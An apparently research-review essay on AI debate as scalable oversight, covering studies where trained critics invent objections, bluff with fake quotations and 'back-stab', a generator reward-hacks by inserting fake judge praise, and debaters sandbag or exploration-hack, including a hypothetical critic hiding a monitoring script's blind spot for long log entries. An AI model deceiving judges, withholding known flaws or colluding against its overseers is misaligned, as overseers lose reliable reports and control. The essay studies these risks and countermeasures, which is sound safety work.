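The larger problem is that the reply holds only if the model is both honest and well informed. When the model is wrong, both copies believe the wrong answer, and the copy assigned the correct one is the one that argues badly.

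A dishonest model may deliberately argue better for a false answer than for a true one. Khan and colleagues caution that they tested models with a propensity for honesty, and that debate may not suit deceptive ones. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), a study of how oversight holds up as the supervised model gets stronger, likewise assumes that both debaters "faithfully engage in an adversarial debate" and warns that advanced ones might work together to deceive the judge. If a model aimed to make a false answer win, two copies of it could do this without communicating. The copy assigned the false answer would argue as well as it could, and the copy assigned the true answer would argue slightly worse than it could. A judge who had learned from honest models to distrust the weaker advocate would then be easier to fool than a judge who had never noticed effort.

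## What training debaters to win does to weak advocacy

A model that argues half-heartedly for answers it disbelieves loses debates it could have won. If training rewards winning, its half-hearted speeches should get less reward than its better ones, so it should gradually stop writing them.

Training a debater to win can improve its speeches even on a side that usually loses. Suppose a model writes four speeches for a false answer, and the judge gives that answer a 0%, 10%, 10% and 40% chance of being right after reading each one. Many training methods compare each speech's score with the average for the same prompt, which is 15% here. The fourth speech is well above average, so training makes speeches like it more likely, even though it would still usually lose. The first speech, which might be a concession, becomes less likely.

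Training can only reinforce what a model writes, so it would not correct a model that deliberately kept its best arguments out of its speeches. Nobody has reported a model doing this in the experiments below.

### Picking the most persuasive speech

When Khan and colleagues used best-of-N sampling, a copy of the judge model evaluated each draft alongside a dummy reply in which the opponent merely insisted that its own answer was better. The draft it rated most likely to win went into the debate.

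Making consultants more persuasive helped wrong answers more than right ones. Khan and colleagues suspect that drawing many drafts gave the models a chance to explore deceptive approaches. With the most persuasive consultants, GPT-4-Turbo judged 54% of consultancies correctly. Judge accuracy in consultancy is 50% plus half the difference between how often right and wrong answers win, so right answers won only 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

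The effort gap may have been closing, but a ceiling effect would produce the same pattern, because a consultant that already wins nine times in ten when it argues for the right answer can't improve much there.

In debate, selecting persuasive speeches helped the correct side more. Khan and colleagues rated their debaters separately for right and wrong answers, and debaters with higher overall ratings had a bigger advantage when arguing for the right answer. This is probably mainly because debaters could quote the story and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. Stronger debaters used more genuine quotations, and longer ones. Judges became much more accurate when debaters could use only quotations, and less accurate when they could use only arguments. Selecting persuasive speeches therefore partly meant selecting good evidence, and the story usually contains more good evidence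 for the right answer.

A consultant can also quote the story, but no opponent is there to quote the lines it leaves out. In 74% of the consultancies that misled human judges, the judge failed to get the consultant to produce some key piece of evidence.

The opponent's speeches also seem to have made the wrong answer harder to defend. As the transcript grew, the model that rated the drafts scored those for the wrong answer as less and less convincing. It's odd, then, that extra rounds of debate didn't make judges more accurate.

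Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, applied the same method to ten programming questions. When they selected the solutions a judge found most persuasive, the solutions won more often but were less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect. Also selecting the most persuasive critiques made only a small difference, which could easily be chance. This suggests that having a critic matters more than making the critic as persuasive as possible, though ten questions is a very small sample.

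If honesty training has made a wholehearted case for a false answer very rare, all 16 drafts that best-of-N chooses from may be half-hearted. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking*, point out that reinforcement learning can get further. Each round of training changes what the model tends to write, so small steps can lead to behaviour that the original model would almost never have produced.

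### Training on both sides of a question

In Anthropic's 2023 progress update, Ansh Radhakrishnan reported training debaters with reinforcement learning. Two copies of a model based on Claude 2 each wrote one speech defending a different answer to a question about a QuALITY text, without seeing the other's speech. The judge, which couldn't read the text, scored each answer, and each debater's reward was its own answer's score minus its opponent's. The model trained on both sides of 1,586 questions.

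The model's Elo rating rose with training, and best-of-N sampling raised it further. Radhakrishnan read about 30 debates without knowing which version of the model had written them, and thought that training had taught it to find the best evidence for whichever answer it had to defend.

One question was about a magazine article on how a president might conduct an affair in secret. The article's cleverest plan involves a hotel room with a connecting door to an aide's room. The most heavily trained debater had to argue that the most foolproof plan was to get the First Lady's permission. It quoted the article's warnings about the connecting door, argued that permission would remove all of those risks, and called this "undoubtedly the most sensible and foolproof approach". The debater showed no obvious reluctance, though a single transcript can't show that the effort gap had closed.

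Radhakrishnan also charted the Elo ratings separately for right and wrong answers, but drew no conclusion about whether one side had gained more. Judge accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 steps of training. Most of that improvement probably came from the judge, which was learning from the correct answers at the same time. For any given version of the judge, stronger debaters didn't clearly lead to better verdicts. A difference in skill between the two debaters did affect the verdicts a lot, which is a reason to care about effort gaps.

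An earlier version of the experiment, in which the judge did not learn, went wrong when the debater began opening its speeches for the wrong answer with a stock phrase. It would say that the other answer might look correct at first glance, but that its own had better support. The judge favored speeches with this phrase, so training reinforced it.

This is a very clear leak, because the debater used the phrase to defend wrong answers, and anyone who noticed the pattern could have picked the right answer without reading the rest of the speech. The habit stopped being a problem when Radhakrishnan trained the judge as well, presumably because a judge that learns from correct answers soon learns to distrust such a phrase. But training the judge this way requires questions with known answers. On other questions, training could replace a debater's hesitation with a new sign of disbelief that the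 judge finds persuasive.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show a significant improvement in judge accuracy from training debaters. It also used QuALITY, with each debater defending the wrong answer half the time.

Closing an effort gap should by itself make the judge less accurate here, because debaters that have read the story usually know the right answer. In the earlier example, a gap of 1 in log-odds raised the judge's accuracy from 70% to 86% when the model was right. If training closed that gap, the advantage from truth alone would have to grow from 0.85 to 1.85 to keep the judge at 86%.

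The rise in overall accuracy is consistent with several possibilities. The gap may have been small to begin with, or training may have brought out enough better evidence for the truth to outweigh the loss. The gap may also have grown, if the model found it easier to improve arguments it already believed.

### A critic that stopped conceding

In 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems and attack the solutions. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. As the generator, the model could give any answer, but as the critic it argued that the solution was wrong. The two roles split the judge's votes, so if the generator's reward was r, the critic's was 1 − r.

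The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that but soon overtook the judge, so after that a weaker model was supervising a stronger one.

Kenton and colleagues compared this game with two ways of training the generator alone. The generator's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% with rewards from the judge and no critic, 74.7% with a critic, and 77.3% with rewards based on the true answers. Adding a critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on a fallible judge and training on the true answers.

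The two-point gain is small, and it comes from three training runs without a critic and four with one. The critic helped more after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the generator kept earning more reward while its accuracy fell, a failure known as reward hacking. It learned to add remarks to its solutions that praised its own work, written as if by the judge or the critic. In one case, it gave the wrong answer to a counting puzzle and added comments such as "Bob can't find flaws" and "Easy win," and the judge accepted the solution. Bob is the critic's name, though this version of the game had no critic. When trained with a critic, the generator didn't develop this habit and its accuracy held up.

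The critic also changed during training, often conceding early on that the solution was right but rarely doing so by the end. This happened even though Kenton and colleagues usually prompted it to be an "Honest Broker", whose first duty was to the truth and who should confirm a correct solution. They also tried a prompt that asked for the strongest evidence against the solution and instructed the critic never to suggest that the solution was correct. By the end of training, the critic behaved the same way under both prompts.

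Training gradually removes concessions, whatever the prompt asks for, because conceding can't earn a critic more reward than objecting and will often earn it less. A critic that confirms a correct solution can expect a reward of zero, since the judge will give all eight votes to the generator. An invented objection that wins one vote earns 0.125.

The experiment shows that a reward for winning can override an explicit instruction to be honest, which makes it more plausible that such a reward could also override honesty training. The early concessions aren't good evidence of a trained reluctance to deceive, because the critic may have just been following its prompt.

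Most of the solutions are right, so a critic that never concedes will argue for something false in most debates. At the generator's peak, that would be about three in four. The critic could probably have recognised many of these correct solutions. When Kenton and colleagues trained it separately to classify solutions as right or wrong, using the true answers, it learned to do this reasonably well. But they didn't ask the critic in the main experiment what it believed, so nobody knows how often it attacked a solution it thought was right.

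In two critiques from the second half of training, the critic sounded equally certain about a real error and an invented one. In the first, the generator had minimised an expression by assuming that a certain quantity could reach its lower bound, and the critic correctly pointed out that it can't. In the second, the generator had correctly found when three logarithms form a geometric sequence, and the critic made up an objection to how the solution handled a special case. Both critiques declared the solution wrong and claimed a "single, outcome-changing error", a phrase from the prompt. The judge worked through the algebra and got both verdicts right, but the critic's tone would not have helped it tell the two cases apart.

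More often, the late critic pointed to steps that the generator really had skipped, or quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real. The quibbles occasionally won a vote but rarely a majority.

### Debaters told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also ran the game with a judge they had weakened by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve a problem by itself. The critic learned to bluff this judge, often successfully. It made up quotations from the solution, falsely accused the generator of misreading the problem, and used bold type and capitals for emphasis.

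Letting the generator reply helped a good deal. With replies, training against the weakened judge produced a generator almost as accurate as training against the normal judge without them. But the generator too began using capitals and accusations in its replies.

In further runs, Kenton and colleagues told the players to mislead the judge. They instructed the generator to solve each problem privately and then present a wrong answer with one well-hidden mistake. It was bad at this at first, and in one early solution it showed that its method found no answer, then gave 1024 anyway. Sometimes it revealed the plan, as when it wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

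With training, the generator learned to ignore the instruction to mislead instead of getting better at following it. It went back to solving the problems correctly, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as without that instruction. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a correct solution was the easier way to win.

Training did not correct the critic in the same way. The critic had instructions to bring about the wrong verdict every time, by attacking correct solutions and defending incorrect ones. Before training had much effect, it was vague and pedantic, missed obvious errors and sometimes conceded when the mathematics was plainly flawed. Later, with the weakened judge, it made up arithmetic errors and often bluffed, and the judge's verdicts got worse. The generator's accuracy still improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

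The difference between the players makes sense given what each is rewarded for. The generator can change its answer, so it can win by dropping the lie. The critic earns reward only when the judge rejects the solution, so training should discourage it from following an instruction to defend a wrong solution. An instruction to invent a flaw in a correct solution matches what the reward already encourages.

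These runs provide limited evidence about the effort gap, because the generator stopped giving answers it disbelieved and so never became a better advocate for them. Only the critic couldn't switch sides, and it became more willing to argue dishonestly for its side. The misbehaviour was also mild, since the model was only following a prompt. A model that had learned to mislead people in earlier training might not stop so easily, and Kenton and colleagues leave that test to future work.

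### Spurious objections

Wells and colleagues trained debaters in a similar game and got a less reassuring result. A 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 proposed and criticised solutions to competition mathematics problems, and a much smaller Llama model acted as judge. In the longer version of the game, the proposer replied to the critique and then the critic had the last word. The debaters' instructions contained a note about seeking the truth.

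The critic learned to attack every proposal harshly, correct or not, with phrases such as "fails to meet the standard of a complete proof". After about 50 steps of training in the longer game, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. Using Qwen3 itself as the judge slowed the decline but didn't prevent it.

The critic also learned a trick that Wells and colleagues call a "back-stab". It agreed in its first turn that the proposal looked correct, then declared it wrong in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. This is worse than never conceding, because it would badly mislead a judge that had learned to trust a critic's agreement.

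Even so, the proposer's solutions kept getting more accurate. A proposer can learn from a judge that rejects almost everything, as long as correct solutions do somewhat better than incorrect ones. If the judge rejects 80% of correct solutions and 95% of incorrect ones, a correct solution earns four times as much reward on average as an incorrect one. The proposer stops learning only when the critic's attacks work equally well against correct and incorrect solutions.

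Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the game, under which the critic gains nothing by being honest and speaks last. They suggest making closing statements simultaneous and penalizing the critic heavily when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious. They aren't sure these changes would be enough, since the critic might respond to each one with a subtler trick.

The critic also spoke last in the main version of Kenton and colleagues' game, but their judge remained fairly reliable, so speaking last can't be the whole problem. A more important difference may be that Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. In early experiments without a limit, their critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. They now think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.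 Kenton and colleagues also used harder problems. The Qwen3 model could already solve most of its problems before training, so critics had few real mistakes to find.

Wells and colleagues present their main results from a single random seed and call them signs of life, so the exact course of training may not be typical. But both teams, using different models and problems, saw critics stop being candid when candour wasn't rewarded.

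### What a concession was worth

Whether an honest critic concedes or objects is useful to a judge, even before the judge looks at any mathematics. Suppose 75% of solutions are right, and an honest critic concedes on 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. A concession then raises the probability that a solution is right from 75% to about 92%, and an objection lowers it to about 43%.

Once the critic objects to everything, the fact that it objects gives the judge no information, and the judge is back at 75%. The judge can then do better only by checking what the critic wrote. Debate is supposed to work this way, and by that standard a critic is doing its job when it bluffs, whereas conceding only passes on its opinion.

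Whether the trade is good therefore depends on the judge. Kenton and colleagues' normal judge could check the algebra, so it lost little when the critic stopped conceding. The weakened judge couldn't check it and believed made-up quotations. This is awkward for debate, because people most need help with questions whose answers they can't check themselves.

Developers might be able to keep the honest signal by asking a copy saved from before debate training what it believes, or by leaving the critic untrained. The small best-of-N experiment by Gould and colleagues suggests that leaving the critic untrained does little harm, and Wells and colleagues mention forthcoming work in which an unchanged critic may do better than a trained one. But when Kenton and colleagues tried critics that didn't learn, in preliminary experiments, the results were no better than with no critic. These findings may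 differ because of how strongly the generator was optimized against the critic. Picking the best of 20 drafts gives much less opportunity to find mistakes that a fixed critic misses than a long training run does.

Another option is to reward the critic for leading the judge to the true verdict, which gives it a reason to support correct solutions. When Kenton and colleagues tried this, the critic improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too hard to sway or its votes were too noisy. This approach also requires the true answers, and anyone who had them could train the generator on them directly. The critic could also be free to agree, as in the experiments in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, but those experiments didn't train it to win.

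It's less clear how learning to bluff affects the model outside debates. In both training studies, one model played both roles, so every update that made the critic more willing to invent an objection also changed the model that people would later use to solve problems. The solutions became more accurate, but neither study tested whether the trained model was more likely to deceive people in other settings, and accuracy on mathematics problems wouldn't reveal that. Wells and colleagues note that dishonest critiques could be acceptable to someone who cares only about the quality of the proposals. That argument seems weaker if dishonesty learned in debates can carry over to other settings.

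### Models without honesty training

Researchers could also try to remove weak advocacy by using helpful-only models, as the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues proposed. The case for this is strongest in inference-only experiments, which don't reduce a debater's reluctance by rewarding it for winning. Measured judge accuracy might well fall, but the lower figure would better show how well debate works when the debaters really try.

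None of the debate studies compares a helpful-only model with the released version of the same system. The closest evidence is the conspiracy-theory experiment by Costello and colleagues, in which removing GPT-4o's safeguards made little difference. However, the model had no opponent in that experiment.

The 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues started with a model that they describe as having had supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. They don't mention training on human feedback, yet the model conceded often at first. But it was prompted to concede, and a model can learn honesty from examples as well as from feedback.

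A helpful-only model might also argue badly for a false answer because it lacks skill. When Kenton and colleagues told the generator to deceive, it was willing, but it made unexplained leaps and revealed that it was deceiving. Removing honesty training might make a model more willing to defend a false answer without making it better at doing so, and only practice would improve its skill.

Debate training provides practice, and it may also make the starting model matter less. Wells and colleagues distinguish between what sets where training begins, such as the prompts and the initial model, and what determines where it leads, such as the order of turns and the rewards. They suspect that the effects of the starting point may fade with enough training. The critics that had opposite prompts but ended up behaving alike are an example. If the effects of honesty training fade in the same way, a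 helpful-only model and its released counterpart would become equally willing debaters, and the choice between them would matter mainly in experiments that don't train the debaters.

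## Sandbagging: debaters that hold back on purpose

Rewarding a model for winning should gradually change its behavior if it argues weakly only because of its earlier training, but may not if it holds back in order to lose.

A debater is sandbagging when it deliberately makes a weaker case for its assigned side than it could. *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, a 2025 analysis from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes hiding an ability from deliberately failing to develop one. A debater would be hiding an ability if it spotted a fatal objection and left it out, and failing to develop one if it deliberately avoided getting better at spotting objections.

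### One speech with four explanations

Suppose an AI company wants to know whether a new script for monitoring its AI agents is reliable enough to use. Two copies of a model debate the question before a human judge. The script skips any log entry longer than 10,000 characters, so an agent could hide a forbidden command inside a very long entry. The critic, the copy arguing against the script, complains that the documentation is thin, the variable names are confusing and the test set is small, but never mentions the skipped entries. The other copy replies that the script passed all its tests, and the judge approves it.

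The critic may have been unable to do better because it read the line about long entries but didn't see what it allowed. It may have noticed the problem but thought the script good enough overall, and argued mildly because its training had made it reluctant to press a case it didn't believe. It may not have cared about the result, so it listed the usual complaints about code and stopped looking. Or it may have known that pointing out the skipped entries would win the debate, and kept quiet because it wanted the company to use a monitor that would miss some entries.

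Only the last of these is sandbagging, though the transcript is the same in every case. A sandbagging model need not have a sinister motive. If it sincerely thought the script was safe, it might hold back to stop the judge from rejecting a useful tool. This would still differ from trained reluctance, because the model would be arguing badly to change the verdict. It would have no reason to hold back if the verdict no longer mattered, whereas a trained habit would probably persist.

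### Why a debater might want to lose

Debate gives the two debaters zero-sum rewards, but they may also care about something else. If the model wants the company to use the script, both copies want "yes" to win, including the one that has to argue "no".

The formula from Holland and colleagues, U = Φ + λΨ, shows when this would matter. Φ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If Ψ is 1 when the judge approves the script and 0 otherwise, λ measures how much the model cares about approval compared with winning.

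| Verdict | Value to the copy defending the script | Value to the critic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge approves the script | 1 + λ | λ | 1 + 2λ |
| The judge rejects the script | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The critic prefers to lose when λ is greater than 1. The two rewards always add up to 1, but the total value to the copies is higher when the judge approves the script, so they are no longer really opponents. With λ at 0.5, the critic still prefers to win. A mild preference about the answer therefore isn't enough to make a debater lose a debate on purpose, at least if arguing well has no downside for it.

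The copies can do this without communicating, because only the critic has to hold back. Collusion takes more coordination when either copy could expose what they both want to hide. *A Conceptual Framework for Reasoning about Exploration Hacking* (Brown, Kirch and colleagues, 2026) suggests that copies of one model might coordinate by each expecting the other to reason the same way. The copies would have to work out that they are the same model, and they would need shared goals that don't come from their prompts, which tell them to oppose each other.

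Copies of a model sometimes cooperate when it benefits them. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), copies of one language model acted as rival sellers in a simulated market. Copies of Claude settled close to the monopoly price in 17 of 20 runs, while copies of a GPT model usually drifted above it. Sellers can all earn more by keeping prices high, but two debaters can't both win, so they need a reason outside the debate to collude, such as wanting the company to use the script.

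In 2018, Irving and colleagues considered a more drastic possibility, in which a debater hacks the computer system running the debate so that both sides win forever. In the monitor example, the reward works as the developers intended, and the only problem is that the critic puts another goal ahead of it.

### Why training might not remove it

A critic that loses debates on purpose gets less reward, so training should correct it, but only if it sometimes writes a better speech. If every speech it writes about the monitor has a 10% chance of winning, none is better than average and the model learns nothing. If one speech reveals the problem with long entries and has a 60% chance of winning, training makes similar speeches more likely.

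Exploration hacking means avoiding such slips so that training never reinforces them, which requires the critic to be very consistent. A critic that mentions the skipped entries in one speech in a thousand will slip about 20 times in 20,000 speeches. If the rate is one in a million, the chance of any slip in 20,000 speeches is only about 2%.

How hard it is for a debater to hold back depends on what it is trying to withhold. Redwood Research argues that exploration hacking is easiest when a model already knows which action would earn a high reward, and when that action is very different from what it would otherwise do. The critic that knows about the skipped entries is in this position, since it can discuss documentation at length without mentioning them by accident. A debater would find it much harder to avoid becoming more persuasive in general, because it doesn't know in advance which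 changes of style or structure will sway the judge. Debate training could therefore make a model a better advocate while it still withheld a particular fact.

*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) formally defines exploration hacking by two conditions. On some of the training questions, the model must almost never produce the behaviour the developers want. It must also be capable of that behaviour, which one could show by getting it with a similar prompt or after a small change to the model's weights. The paper informally describes exploration hacking as strategic, but neither condition requires a motive, so a critic with a strong enough trained reluctance could meet both.

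A habit of holding back can also survive training without any plan to preserve it. Brown and colleagues break its removal into five steps. Training has to include questions on which the model would hold back, and the model has to fail to hold back on some of them. That failure has to change the reward, the reward has to change the model, and the change has to carry over to other questions. If training never includes a question about monitors, or the judge doesn't understand why long log entries matter, the critic's silence can last. So a habit that outlasts training isn't evidence that the model tried to preserve it.

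Developers might not notice the damage directly. In Kenton and colleagues' debate training, users of the finished system get only the first debater's answer, and the critic is there only to make the reward more accurate during training. A critic that held back would let the first debater learn to give users bad answers, but would never give them any itself.

### The checks in the debate safety case

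Buhl and colleagues outline a safety argument that requires training to get close to a global equilibrium, where neither debater could earn much more reward by playing differently. Developers would see the reward level off as training approached that point, but they would also see this if both debaters were withholding the same arguments.

They therefore add a condition, an "exploration guarantee", which is evidence that the model isn't giving up substantial reward by leaving good strategies untried. They say that having no way to obtain this evidence is a major gap. They also claim that exploration hacking is the main remaining obstacle to equilibrium, but describe this as mostly a hunch.

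One check they propose is to freeze one debater and keep training the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, the other debater probably hadn't been neglecting a better strategy. In the monitor example, the company would freeze the copy defending the script and train the critic further. If the critic began to mention long entries, the defender would start losing, and the company would know that the debate hadn't been close to equilibrium.

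Developers can also check for sandbagging by sampling many answers from a trusted model and using the best to estimate what the debater should have found. The trusted model would probably be weaker, since developers are more certain about what weak models are doing. If it spots the problem with long entries in 2% of its critiques, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 100 critiques will mention it. If a stronger critic never mentions the problem in thousands of speeches, the omission needs some explanation other than inability.

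Neither check is designed to reveal a motive. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* (2025) suggests changing information that shouldn't affect the task and seeing whether performance changes, which might reveal one. The company could show the critic the same script but tell it the script monitors orders in an online shop. The four explanations then predict different combinations of results.

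| Why the critic left out the objection | More training against a frozen opponent | Many critiques from a trusted, weaker model | The same script, described as monitoring a shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The critic improves slowly or not at all | They probably miss the problem too | Little change |
| Trained reluctance | The critic improves | They may include the objection | Little change |
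| Indifference | The critic improves | They may include the objection | Little change |
| Sandbagging | No improvement unless the critic slips | They may include the objection | The critic improves, if it doesn't care about shops |

More training works worst against a critic that is holding back on purpose, the case it is most needed for. A critic trying to get the script approved can stay silent through the extra training too, and the defender's reward won't fall. The check would be more convincing if the company trained a different model as the critic and had no reason to think it shared the first model's goals.

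The trusted model can only set a minimum for what the debater should have found. If an objection is too subtle for the weaker trusted model, its samples won't contain it, so they can't be used to tell whether the stronger debater withheld the objection or missed it too.

Changing the story comes closest to isolating sandbagging, but it isn't decisive. Earlier training could have made the model reluctant to discuss weaknesses in AI monitoring but willing to discuss them in shop software. The model might also realise that the shop is a test.

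Buhl and colleagues list four more ideas. One is to train a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. This model would probably do well on reluctant or indifferent debaters, whose better speeches sometimes appear in the training data, but badly on a sandbagger that never used its best arguments during training.

Two of the ideas involve looking inside the model, either to explain why training stopped improving it or to find extra training examples that would have an unusually large effect on its reward. If training on a single speech about long entries suddenly made the critic good at finding many other flaws, it probably had the skill already. That would be evidence against inability, but a reluctant, indifferent or sandbagging critic could respond the same way. An internal explanation might distinguish these three if it showed the critic representing the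 flaw and then suppressing it because of the verdict, but researchers can't yet reliably produce such explanations.

The last idea is to build models that hold back by design and test whether training can make them stop. This would measure how well the training works on known sandbaggers, but it wouldn't show which of the four explanations applies to the critic a judge is evaluating.

Buhl and colleagues think it is an advantage that they don't have to define scheming or prove that a model is doing it. This seems right for a safety case, since a flawed monitor is equally dangerous whether the critic missed the flaw or hid it. The motive still matters for choosing a remedy. More training should help a critic that missed the flaw, but it could teach a sandbagging critic to hold back less noticeably.

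Developers could also plant flaws and train debaters to point them out, as Redwood Research recommends. A sandbagger could learn to report the kind of flaw that people plant while staying silent about flaws that no person would find. But it might misjudge which flaws people know about, and training it to report a flaw it had meant to hide could make it less inclined to hide others. Redwood's earlier experiments gave only mixed support for the idea that training on a few such mistakes would quickly stop the sandbagging altogether.

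A commenter on the forum version of Buhl and colleagues' sketch objected that the exploration guarantee assumes away most of the difficulty. In the worst case, it would require a way to make an AI reveal anything it knows that people could verify, even a secret password that random sampling would never produce. That may be almost as hard as aligning the AI. The commenter thought particular cases were quite manageable at some levels of capability. The objection is strong against a universal guarantee but much weaker against a narrower one, such as a guarantee that debaters are raising the objections a competent engineer would raise.

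Even a perfect guarantee would help only if the judge rewarded the right things. Buhl and colleagues note that more exploration doesn't necessarily help when the reward is bad. For example, the critics that learned to invent objections had explored well, but they were rewarded for the wrong thing.

### Whether models do this

Nobody appears to have observed a debater sandbagging of its own accord. Carro and colleagues found in 2025 that models won more often when arguing for what they believed, but the results don't suggest that any model was trying to lose. They also don't show whether the pattern will persist in much more capable systems.

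The closest test is *Exploration Hacking in AI Debate* (2026), in which Brown, Kirch and colleagues studied debaters that they had trained or instructed to hold back on health questions. In one of the two experiments, the sandbagging lasted longer when the judge was weaker, but in the other the choice of judge made little difference. Longer debates also made it last longer. The debaters agreed with each other less on health questions than on other topics, which counts against the collusion the researchers had suspected. The sandbagging seems to have lasted mainly because improvement on other topics stopped carrying over to health, even though the debaters held back clumsily and the judges tended to penalise them for it.

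The last result is the most worrying for debate, because a developer who saw steady improvement on ordinary questions would have little reason to suspect that performance on a rarer topic was lagging. But the models were small and the questions were multiple-choice. The debaters in the second experiment could also choose and change their answers, so holding back meant giving a wrong answer, not arguing badly for an assigned one. The experiments are therefore better evidence on whether debate training can remove sandbagging than on whether sandbagging causes weak advocacy.

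More evidence comes from other tasks. Jang and colleagues found that models built to underperform could resist training meant to bring out their abilities, and that current frontier models sometimes reason about holding back when they know enough about their training. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that one frontier model often secretly undermined simulated work it objected to, while most others did not. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers.

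This last finding is a problem for an otherwise attractive test. Someone who doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test should do about as well as chance, so a score well below chance implies that they know the answers and are avoiding them. One could give a critic four objections to the monitoring script, only one of them fatal, repeat this across many similar debates, and count how often it picks the fatal one. If it did so 5% of the time, instead of the 25% expected by chance, that would rule out inability. But a critic that was holding back on purpose could always pick the first objection on a shuffled list, which would score about 25% and look like ignorance.

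Evidence from other tasks makes it plausible that current models sometimes sandbag deliberately in debates, though this is probably uncommon. Published debates have not shown it, but that is only weak evidence against it, because most of them were about science-fiction stories, school mathematics and other subjects where a model has no obvious reason to favor one side. A debate about whether to install a monitor on the model itself would be a stronger test.

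## Letting debaters choose their own answer

If a model argues badly for answers it believes are wrong, a developer could stop assigning it those answers. The model would instead choose an answer and argue for it. Concessions and half-hearted arguments should then become rare, at least from the debater that chose.

A model that chooses its own answer might pick the one it believes is true or the one it expects the judge to accept. If simply asked the question, it will usually give the answer it believes, but training that rewards winning pushes it towards whatever the judge will accept. The case for letting models choose depends on these two answers usually being the same.

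### Why a dishonest model might choose the truth

Fabien Roger gives the best-known version of that case in *Open consultancy* (2024). Roger imagines a developer with a two-answer question, a trustworthy judge who isn't an expert, and an AI expert that may be working against the developer. In ordinary consultancy, the developer assigns the expert a side at random. In open consultancy, the expert picks a side and writes a justification, and the judge estimates how likely that side is to be right. That estimate is the expert's reward. After training, the developer takes whichever side the expert picks as the answer.

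Letting the expert choose its side works only if training makes it pick whichever side earns more reward and it can estimate how convincing its best case for each side would be. Its best case for the truth also has to be more convincing than its best case for the falsehood. Under these conditions, the expert picks the truth even if it would rather mislead the developer. A model with the goal of getting a company to install a flawed monitoring script would still argue against the script, because that would earn more reward.

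Ordinary consultancy also needs the truth to be more convincing, since otherwise the judge couldn't do better than chance. Roger therefore thinks that letting the expert choose does almost no harm. The exception is when the falsehood is more convincing. A deceptive open consultant then gets the question wrong every time, whereas random assignment can still be right half the time. Roger replies that a developer who knew this about a question should have flipped a coin instead of consulting an AI. He thinks developers should be able to recognise the kinds of question on which they have no signal, which seems optimistic when the subject is beyond the judge's expertise.

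One of Roger's toy models shows how open consultancy could even beat debate. Suppose a case for the true answer leaves the judge 60% confident in it on average, and a case for the false answer leaves the judge 58% confident in that. Individual cases vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the expert can't predict how. In a debate, the judge compares one case of each kind and sides with the more convincing one. The true answer wins with probability

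Φ(2 / (10√2)) ≈ 56%,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An open consultant that wants the highest expected reward picks the true answer every time, because 60 is more than 58. Training has averaged out the noise in the judge's reactions.

The averaging works against the truth when the false answer has the higher average. If the two averages were swapped, debate would still get the question right 44% of the time, but open consultancy never would. If the true answer has the higher average on 90% of questions, open consultancy is right on 90% and debate on about 54%. But the consultant would make the same mistakes every time, so asking it again wouldn't reveal them.

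Roger calls the assumptions somewhat unrealistic. If the expert could predict how convincing the judge would find each case, it would pick whichever happened to be more convincing and be right only 56% of the time, the same as debate. Another assumption is that reading the two cases side by side doesn't change how convincing either one is, which leaves out the main reason for holding a debate.

Roger mentions another advantage that is directly relevant to weak advocacy. A model that chooses its side can work out a hard mathematics problem first and then defend whatever answer it reaches. A debater with an assigned answer can't safely do this, because half the time the working will lead to its opponent's answer. Khan and colleagues' debaters were in this position when they slipped in an error and then pointed it out.

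Roger gave a 70% probability that open consultancy would beat both debate and ordinary consultancy on the QuALITY stories if developers trained the expert with reinforcement learning. No experiment described so far tests that prediction. The 2026 training study by Kenton and colleagues comes closest, because training a generator only on the judge's verdicts is nearly the same as open consultancy. The generator there did better on mathematics problems with a critic.

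### When the falsehood is easier to argue

In a reply to *Open consultancy*, Akbir Khan, first author of the 2024 study of persuasive debaters, disputed the assumption that the truth is more convincing than a falsehood when a judge hears only one side. He said he could write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational. A judge who knows little mathematics might accept either argument alone, but in a debate the judge would see both and could accept only one.

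Khan's point is that the same argument may persuade a judge in one protocol and fail in another. In debate, the judge's confidence in the two answers has to add up to 100%, but in consultancy the judge's confidence after hearing each case separately does not. A judge might be 88% confident in the truth after hearing only the case for it, and 92% confident in the falsehood after hearing only the case for that, yet favour the truth three to one after hearing both. An open consultant would then choose the falsehood. Khan expected this to matter most where the judge lacks expertise, and thought that a scheming consultant would take every such opportunity.

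The persuasion experiments with people give him some support. In the conspiracy-theory study by Costello and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 was more persuasive when arguing for the theories, and Gemini 3 Pro when arguing against them. A reward based on people's final belief would therefore have pushed Claude towards promoting the theories and Gemini towards debunking them.

Roger accepted that open consultancy will probably work less well than debate for very capable AIs, largely because the way arguments interact matters. He thought it was unclear when and on which tasks this starts to matter, and said only experiments could settle it.

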